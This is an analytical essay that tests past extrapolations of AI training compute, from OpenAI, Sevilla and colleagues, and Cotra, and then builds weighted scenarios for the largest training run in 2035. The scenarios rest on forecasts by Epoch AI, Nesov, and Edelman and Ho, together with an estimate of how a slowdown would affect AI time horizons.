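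AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* raised a different doubt, that fast growth in compute could be a sign that progress is becoming more expensive. This has happened in drug development, where research spending has grown exponentially while progress has only stayed steady. Anyone who expects AI to be different needs to give reasons.

### The 2022 rates

Sevilla and colleagues made no forecast for 2026 in their 2022 paper, the source of Sharma's 4.2×. They hoped to improve other people's forecasts and warned readers not to jump to strong conclusions from a dataset that probably contained mistakes.

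A fair test should start from a model that came out after the fit. Google announced PaLM in April 2022, two months after the paper. Its 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens give 2.5×10^24 FLOP under the 6ND rule. Four years of growth at 4.2× a year multiply this by 311, to about 8×10^26 FLOP in April 2026. Another five months, up to the release of GPT-6 Astra, bring it to 1.4×10^27. The estimate for that model is about 10^27, so the projection was close, at about 40% above the estimate.

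But the paper contains several growth rates, and they give quite different results from the same starting point:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Growth per year | Projection for September 2026 (FLOP) | Compared with 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 milestone systems | 5.6 months | 4.4× | 1.8×10^27 | 1.8 times too high |
| Record-setting models, without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 7.5 months | 3.0× | 3×10^26 | 3 times too low |
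| 16 large-scale models | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 10^26 | 10 times too low |
| Record-setting models, with both AlphaGo systems | about 12 months | 2× | 5×10^25 | 20 times too low |

In early 2022, a forecaster interested in the largest runs had good reason to choose one of the slower rates. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserved the most attention, but they cautioned against fitting record-setters because a few outliers could dominate the result. The fit that proved most accurate was based mostly on smaller models. I see no obvious reason for their growth rate to have matched that of the largest runs over the next four years, and the match may have been luck.

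 Growth among the largest models also sped up after 2022, for reasons outside the data.

Sevilla and colleagues had suggested causes for the earlier slowdown, including the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of getting thousands of chips to work together, and limited budgets. They noted that OpenAI had received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, which might have been its entire computing budget. Three years later, xAI spent about that much on Grok 4 alone. A line fitted to models from before 2022 could not have shown that companies would decide to spend so much more.

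### Cotra's spending and price forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, took a different approach in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. She projected how much developers would pay for their most expensive run and how much computation a dollar would buy:

largest affordable run = spending × FLOP per dollar

According to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra's best guess was that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion. In 2022 she revised her price forecast to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar, to allow for a chip two to three times as powerful, prices two to three times lower for big customers, and utilisation of a half instead of a third. Removing these three corrections gives about 3×10^17 to 6×10^17 FLOP per dollar for her 2020 forecast, so a $1 billion run in 2025 would use about 3×10^26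 to 6×10^26 FLOP.

Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025, falls within that range, so Cotra's projection was almost exactly right after five years, though partly because two errors cancelled out. Grok 4 cost half as much as she had expected, but each dollar bought roughly two to three times as much computation as she had expected. Her revised price for computation, combined with a $1 billion budget, gives 3.8×10^27 FLOP, which is nearly eight times too high, although by then she also thought a $1 billion run by 2025 was less likely.

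Other forecasters predicted only the cost. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) gave a median prediction of $35 million for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024. Hadshar reports that this was already too low in 2023. Many of the superforecasters had estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* did much better with $380 million for 2025, although its 90% interval was wide, from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

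Cotra expected that from 2025 spending would double every two years and the price of computation would halve every two and a half. Together these imply growth of 1.9× a year, slower than any of Sharma's scenarios, and a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP in 2035. GPT-6 Astra came fourteen months after Grok 4 and used about twice as much compute. That is close to Cotra's rate, but one pair of models is very little evidence.

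Her compute forecast held up much better than the date she derived from it. Her median for transformative AI was 2050, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers no longer plausible. It attributes the error mainly to her forecast that algorithmic progress would be about 30% a year, when it was actually closer to 200%. She also didn't account for training runs getting longer.

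### The GPT-5 dip

Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer. But the GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI attributed the dip to a change in post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. Developers had usually used about 1% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to productively use much more post-training compute in "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Developers could then cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million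 of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. It used a smaller one because the larger model would have required more experiments, specialised data and time, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, for two reasons. Post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, by one estimate, and would soon make up so much of the total that increasing it further would require a much larger run. OpenAI was also about to get many more chips, including those at Abilene. Epoch AI added that shortages of data or suitable training tasks might keep GPT-6 from using more compute, and that a return to the old trend might be brief.

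A year later, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its largest training run. Epoch AI's prediction was correct, and the new Texas site did supply the chips. The test was fairly easy, though, because Epoch AI had predicted an increase without saying how large it would be.

Extrapolating the old pattern by model number implied about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5 and 10^29 for GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra used 10^27 FLOP, so the projection for GPT-6 was a hundred times too high. Extrapolating by year instead worked well.

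The 2022 growth rate of 4.2× a year was a good forecast for the largest training runs, but it would have been a bad one for the compute behind the most capable models. At that rate, training compute would have grown 36-fold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that most of the best-performing models in that period used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

### Why some extrapolations held

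A larger sample would hardly have improved OpenAI's estimate, even though its own was small. Sevilla and colleagues fitted 31 systems from the same period and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. Excluding the seven largest models gave 4.5 months, and extending the full sample to early 2022 gave 5.7. OpenAI's estimate was fairly accurate for 2012 to 2017, but compute grew unusually fast in those years.

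A close fit did not mean that a trend would last, either. Among the seven large models from AlphaGo to AlphaZero, compute doubled every 3.0 months, and publication date accounted for 95% of the variation. This was one of the tightest fits in the 2022 paper, but growth slowed sharply straight afterwards.

The period was unusual because researchers started with so little hardware. OpenAI's worked examples include AlexNet, which ran on two graphics cards for five or six days, and the later Neural Architecture Search project, which used 800 chips for 28 days. The number of chips rose 400-fold, training time about fivefold and the speed of each chip 2.7-fold, so training compute grew about 5,400-fold. A modest budget covers going from two chips to 800, but the same increase from GPT-6 Astra's 100,000 chips would require 40 million chips.

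Growth since 2022 has also depended on trends that cannot continue indefinitely. Epoch AI finds that training costs are rising 3.5× a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's $500 million in 2025, they would reach Carey's $200 billion limit for the US government around 2030. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5× a year, down from about 6× in 2023. Training runs can therefore keep growing 5× a year only if they use a larger share of the chips or last longer, and lengthening them may stop being worthwhile around 2027.

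These cases are also weak evidence about extrapolation in general because they overlap so much. OpenAI's sample and the 2022 sample share the years from 2012 to 2017, and every test here ends with the same few training runs. If OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra by a year, most of the results would have changed together. Many of the estimates used to check the 2022 rate came from Epoch AI, where Sevilla and several co-authors later worked.

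The 2022 rate also looks better because Sharma chose it in hindsight. Sharma adopted it in 2026, after it had held for four years, over the slower rates in the same paper. Those four years are less than half of the nine that Sharma projects.

For a projection of four and a half years from twelve years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of a factor of 3 to 10, depending on the size of the yearly shocks. The actual error was only a factor of 1.4, which suggests luck was involved. For OpenAI's trend, with five years of data and a nine-year horizon, the formula gives a typical error of about a factor of 100 even with the larger shocks. On a log scale, the actual error was nearly three times as large, so a forecaster who used the formula in 2018 could have published a very wide range and still missed.

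## Predictions of where training compute will be in 2035

Several forecasters have predicted how long training compute will keep growing at its recent pace. Many of them expect growth to slow between 2027 and the early 2030s, and most such slowdowns would leave the largest training run of 2035 below even Sharma's Current endpoint of 10^31.4 FLOP. Few forecasters give a figure for 2035 itself, but their arguments are specific enough to extend to that year.

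### Continuing the trend

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, measures recent growth, investigates its causes and assumes that it will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. It projects that training compute will keep growing 4× to 5× a year, and that the largest models of 2030 will use about 1,000 times as much as the leading models of 2025. The cluster for one such model would cost around $200 billion. AI companies' revenue was tripling every year. At that rate, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030, which might justify the expense.

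The report predicts that growth will "likely" continue to 2030. It says the trend could break if investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, chips or energy run short, or AI takes over much of AI research and changes the pace. The report gives no probabilities for these, but its main claim is easy to check. A thousand times Grok 4's compute is 5×10^29 FLOP, and reaching that from GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 would take growth of 4.7× a year for four years. The total is 2.5 times the 2×10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI had found feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to pay for it.

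Five more years at the same pace would give 5×10^32 to 1.6×10^33 FLOP in 2035. The report doesn't extend its projection that far, and one of its footnotes suggests a reason to be cautious about doing so. The report projects that the world's installed AI computing capacity will grow 2.3× a year, and a single frontier run already used about 2.5% of that capacity. If runs grow 4.5× a year, one run would need every AI chip in the world by about 2031. Longer runs could delay that by about a year.

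### Waiting for data centres and chip factories

Edelman and Ho (2025), writing for Epoch AI, predicted a slowdown for a different reason. Investors don't know whether a thousandfold expansion would pay, so they will not fund one in a single step. They are more likely to fund a tenfold expansion, see what it earns and then decide on the next. The pace then depends on the lead time, which runs from planning a project to deploying the model that comes out of it. Larger projects have longer lead times:

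| Investment in compute | What the developer has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

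The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or roughly a year per tenfold increase. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2× a year. Extending this growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to delay it to around 2035.

The direction of this effect is more convincing than its size. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases. If the first takes one extra year and the second takes two, the total delay is less than three years. A five-year delay makes sense only if each increase must also wait the two or three years that projects of this size already need. Edelman and Ho add that lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase instead of 8, although the rest of their article uses a year.

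They also describe ways around the delay. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one or two years would have been normal. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government crash programme could move faster at great expense. If tests of AI models became good at predicting economic returns, investors wouldn't have to wait to see how much each generation earns.

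The argument applies to a company's whole stock of chips, but training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while. Edelman and Ho thought developers might sustain growth of 5× a year for another one or two years by devoting a larger fraction of their chips to training. *AI in 2030*, which the same organisation published in the same year, differs mainly in expecting the trend to last until 2030.

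Spending has not slowed so far. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But construction schedules may be showing the first sign of longer lead times. In a table by Epoch AI, Colossus 2 becomes the largest single site in July 2026, with the computing power of 1.1 million H100s, and no site overtakes it until October 2027. Larger sites then follow quickly, reaching the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. Over those eighteen months, the largest site's computing power grows 2.2× a year, compared with 3.3× a year since 2024. Someone could still announce and finish a bigger site sooner, and a developer can train across several sites.

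### When budgets stop growing

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) starts from the price of the largest training systems. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 A100 chips. In 2024 the largest systems had about 100,000 H100s and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. For 2026 Nesov expected a system of 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene, costing $22 billion to $28 billion. On these figures, computing speed grows 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55× a year, which is almost exactly Sharma's Current rate.

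Most of that growth comes from spending, which rises about 2.35× a year. The rest comes from compute per dollar, which rises about 1.4× a year. If spending keeps rising at this rate, the 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considers borderline plausible. The 2030 system would cost $770 billion, and he thinks nobody will pay that unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

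Once spending levels off, training compute grows only as computation gets cheaper, by 1.4× a year. It then doubles about every 25 months instead of every 6.6, which Nesov describes as growth three to four times slower. At that rate, the 2,000-fold increase he projects for 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat. His projected 2028 system could train a model with about 5×10^28 FLOP in three and a half months, and seven years of growth at 1.4× a year would raise that to only 5×10^29 FLOP in 2035. Sharma's Current endpoint is more than 40 times as high.

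Nesov's hardware prediction for 2026 has turned out roughly right, though late. Epoch AI's table of sites shows Abilene reaching the equivalent of 1.0 million H100s in November 2026, close to the 1.1 million that Nesov's figures imply. But he calculated that such a system could train a model with 4×10^27 FLOP. That is four times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI trained before most of the site was ready.

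Nesov expects developers to run out of text at about the same time as they run out of money. Many current models activate only a small part of their network for each token, or word fragment. This saves computation, but such models need more data to make the best use of a given amount of compute. When 1/32 of the network is active, he estimates that they need 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 under the older rule. At that ratio, a training run of 5×10^28 FLOP needs 1,400 trillion tokens, nearly three times the distinct text on the indexed web. Developers could repeat the text or train on video, but extra compute would then improve models less than before.

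One reader replied with a breakdown based on chip supply rather than a developer's funds. It multiplies the improvement in chips, the growth in chip production and the growth in the share of chips used for one run. For the next three years this gives about the same answer, 1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5, or 3.3× a year. After that, the share can no longer grow, but factories keep expanding. The reader estimates 1.3× from production and 1.2× from better chips, or 1.56× a year. Starting from 5×10^28 FLOP in 2028, this gives 10^30 in 2035, twice Nesov's figure.

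Part of the disagreement is about NVIDIA's profits. If demand weakened, NVIDIA would probably have to cut its margins, and the same budget would buy more chips. Nesov answers that removing the margins entirely would cut a system's cost by at most about 60%. This one-time saving would be equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4× a year.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The supply-side breakdown leads to the best argument for a slowdown, because it doesn't require a guess about investors' patience. The compute of the largest run is

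world capacity × developer's share × run's share of the developer's chips × length of the run

with an allowance for utilisation. The last three factors have ceilings. A developer can't use more than all the world's chips, a run can't use more than all the developer's chips, and runs longer than about nine months don't pay.

World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Sales of new capacity have grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5× a year, and the total's growth will slow towards that rate as recent chips come to make up most of it. Epoch AI sees hints that sales growth is also slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next chips arrive.

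Leading developers have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that it and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, recommendation systems and other uses. OpenAI's computing power had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's tripled in 2025. If two companies started with 20% of the world's computing power, and theirs quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

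The same reasoning applies to the training run. GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 or more Blackwells, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the run used about 12% of its chips. OpenAI had about 11% of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents in operation worldwide. The last two columns give two guesses at how far each share could rise.

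| Factor | GPT-6 Astra | Moderate ceiling | Generous ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of the world's AI chips | 11% | 22% | 33% |
| Run's share of the developer's chips | 12% | 24% | 48% |
| Length of the run | 3.5 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Room for growth in total | | 10-fold | 31-fold |

If world capacity grows 2.5× a year and training runs grow 5× a year, the other factors together have to double every year. At that rate, a tenfold reserve lasts 3.4 years from September 2026, until early 2030, and a 31-fold reserve lasts five years, until the second half of 2031. The starting shares are a little too high because both OpenAI and the world added chips during 2026, and correcting for that could extend both periods by most of a year.

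Developers may also find it hard to use the whole reserve. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Research and development took a larger share in 2024, but most of that compute went to experiments, not final training runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output is growing about 10× a year, while the capacity to supply it grows 3× to 4×. A company facing that shortage gives up a lot of revenue if it uses half its chips to train one model for nine months.

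On this evidence, training compute could keep growing 5× a year until about 2030, but it is very unlikely to do so until 2035 unless chip production speeds up. Growth would then slow to the growth rate of world capacity rather than stop abruptly, since even constant spending keeps adding chips for years.

### The case for faster growth

Chip production could speed up if AI brings in enough revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a pace that Epoch AI considers almost certainly unsustainable. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Unmet demand for AI output makes it costly to reserve chips for training, but it also gives chip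 makers a reason to build more factories.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company would have 40 times as much compute by December 2027. About 10× would come from growth in the world's chips and 4× from the company's rising share of them. Each of the two or three largest developers would then have the equivalent of 15 to 20 million H100s. The projection looks reasonable so far. OpenAI expects data centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, and efficiency improves 1.34× a year, OpenAI would have the equivalent of nearly 20 million H100s.

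Beyond 2027 the case depends on much larger budgets. The industry's spending on chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, growing training compute 4× a year would require spending to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, more than the world economy now produces in a year.

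Fast growth in training compute until 2035 requires AI to make either the economy grow far faster or chips far cheaper. Both are possible in principle. Robots could build data centres and factories, AI systems could design better chips, and shorter lead times would let investors see returns sooner. Some economic models already imply that the world should be investing much more. One of them, GATE, puts the optimal level of AI investment today at $25 trillion, a result that Edelman and Ho call dubious. They regard gains from automation as very speculative. Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up the construction of a chip factory, and any forecast that includes such a speedup before 2035 has to allow time to build the factories.

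### Growth in two stages

A projection with a slowdown needs two growth rates and the year when one replaces the other:

C(2035) = C(2026) × g₁^(s − 2026) × g₂^(2035 − s)

where g₁ is the growth factor before the switch, g₂ is the growth factor after it and s is the year of the switch. Take GPT-6 Astra's 10^27 FLOP as the start and let compute grow 5× a year until 2028, when it reaches 2.5×10^28. If it then grows 2.5× a year, in line with new chip capacity, seven more years multiply it by 610 and the 2035 run takes 1.5×10^31 FLOP. If it grows only 1.5× a year, close to the rates in the debate over Nesov's post, seven years multiply it by 17 and the run takes 4×10^29.

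Growth averages 2.9× a year over the nine years in the first case and 2.0× in the second. Both are well below 3.51×, although each path begins with two years at 5× and starts from a higher anchor than Sharma's.

| Fast growth ends in | Then 2.5× a year | Then 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1.5×10^31 FLOP | 4×10^29 FLOP |
| 2030 | 6×10^31 FLOP | 5×10^30 FLOP |
| 2032 | 2×10^32 FLOP | 5×10^31 FLOP |

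Each additional year of fast growth doubles the result in the middle column and multiplies the result in the right column by 3.3. The date of the slowdown therefore matters about as much as its severity. If fast growth lasts until 2030, which the chip shares seem to permit, and then slows to 2.5× a year, compute in 2035 would be between Sharma's Current and Better endpoints. Fast growth would have to last into 2031 to pass the Better endpoint of 10^32.1 with the same slowdown.

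### Putting weights on the paths

Each of these numbers is still conditional until a forecaster weights the paths. The four paths and three sets of weights here are only illustrations:

| Path from 10^27 FLOP in 2026 | 2035 run (FLOP) | Middle weights | Cautious weights | Bullish weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× a year throughout, after a slump in investment | 4×10^28 | 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 5× until 2028, then 1.5× | 4×10^29 | 35% | 45% | 15% |
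| 5× until 2028, then 2.5× | 1.5×10^31 | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| 4× a year throughout | 3×10^32 | 15% | 5% | 40% |

Each path also covers a range of outcomes, which we assume follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or a factor of about three.

The chance of passing Sharma's Current endpoint shows how the sum works. The two slow paths have practically no chance of passing it, the third has a 34% chance, and the fourth has a 98% chance. With the middle weights, the total is 0.40 × 0.34 + 0.15 × 0.98, or 28%.

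| Result for 2035 | Middle weights | Cautious weights | Bullish weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median run (FLOP) | 10^30.6 | 10^29.7 | 10^31.5 |
| 80% range (FLOP) | 10^28.9 to 10^32.3 | 10^28.4 to 10^31.6 | 10^29.4 to 10^32.8 |
| Chance of passing the Current endpoint | 28% | 13% | 53% |
| Chance of passing the Better endpoint | 13% | 5% | 31% |

The medians differ by a factor of about 60, and the chance of passing the Better endpoint differs by a factor of six, although the growth rates are the same. In the middle column, moving ten percentage points of weight from the second path to the fourth raises that chance from 13% to 20%. People who disagree about 2035 would learn more from comparing the weights they give each path than from comparing medians.

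The median can also mislead. In the middle column, the median of 10^30.6 FLOP falls between the second and third paths, which differ in whether budgets stop growing. Outcomes there are less likely than on either side, so a planner who prepares for exactly that amount is preparing for a compromise between the two paths.

All three sets give Sharma's Optimistic endpoint almost no chance, but only because none of the four paths comes close to it. Someone who expects AI to transform chip production would need to add a fifth path with its own weight. The width of the bell curves is also an assumption, and the errors from applying Farmer and Lafond's method to past training runs would justify wider curves.

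### Forecasts with intervals

Epoch AI built a similar structure for a different question. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the largest training run of each year, then spreads the year's other models below it according to the historical pattern, and finally counts how many exceed a given threshold. Its three scenarios differ mainly in money:

| Scenario | Largest cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 |
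|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 528 |

Each scenario has an 80% interval that covers uncertainty about chip prices, run length and how compute is spread across models. Each interval assumes its scenario's level of investment, and the scenarios themselves have no probabilities, so the predictions leave out most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that uncertainty about hardware and run length spans a factor of 3 to 10, while uncertainty about investment spans a factor of about 300 by 2030.

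The investment figures rest on a fitted line, staff forecasts and an estimate of electricity demand. Thirteen staff members gave medians and ranges for spending in 2028, and the scenarios roughly match the average. The team also added up the electricity that all the projected models would need, found it unreasonably high and lowered the median cluster from $300 billion to $200 billion. Even after a similar cut, the aggressive scenario would need 700 gigawatts for training in 2030.

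Unlike most projections, this one includes an assumption for the years after 2030. In the median scenario, training compute grows 4.6× a year until 2030. Spending growth then falls to 20% a year because power and chips run short, while price-performance keeps improving about 1.3× a year. Together, these give compute growth of 1.56× a year, which happens to equal the estimate in the reply to Nesov. Starting from GPT-6 Astra, training compute reaches about 4×10^30 FLOP in 2035, a sixth of Sharma's Current endpoint.

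Forecasting platforms, which combine the estimates of many volunteers, are less helpful. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) took forecasts until March 2025 and is due to resolve at the end of 2030. In October 2024, the Metaculus median for what appears to be the 2030 date was 72 million petaFLOPS-days, or 6×10^27 FLOP, with half of the probability between 6×10^26 and 10^29. GPT-6 Astra has already passed the lower figure. If compute for the largest run grew 5× a year, it would pass the median in late 2027, and even at 2.5× a year it would do so in 2028. The median looks far too low, much like the superforecasters' estimates of training costs.

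Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* is a question about the size of the largest training run before world output first grows that fast. The estimate is 5.5×10^30 FLOP, with a range from 4×10^28 to 10^39. Only eight people have answered, and the range excludes very little because it spans more than ten orders of magnitude.

These forecasts are also not fully independent of each other. Nesov takes his price trend from Epoch AI, and many of the volunteers probably started from Epoch AI's estimates too. An error in Epoch AI's count of the world's chips would affect most of the forecasts.

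### What slower growth would do to AI's abilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that a slowdown in compute would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to test new ideas. AI progress would then slow more than if algorithms were unaffected.

They measure ability by time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of the software tasks, measured by how long they take people, that it completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew steadily. In the model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve at a rate set by the growth of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow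 in step, then

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

with all growth measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. In OpenAI's record the two grew at nearly the same rate. If its research and training compute grew only 2.5× a year, the horizon would double every nine months, and at 1.5× it would double every 20 or 21.

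Whitfill and colleagues applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth stays close to its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay grows to seven years, because systems reach any given task length later and more of the progress has to happen during the slow years.

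A test of the model compared small and large versions of two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the algorithms stay the same while compute changes. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, with a similar slope in each case. A single shared slope explained 91% of the variation left after allowing for differences between models and tests. But two families are a small sample, and the line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute.

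The more doubtful assumption is that compute alone limits research. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and find better algorithms without many more chips, AI capabilities could improve faster even as compute growth slows. Whitfill and colleagues explicitly exclude this possibility, so their delays apply only if it doesn't happen.
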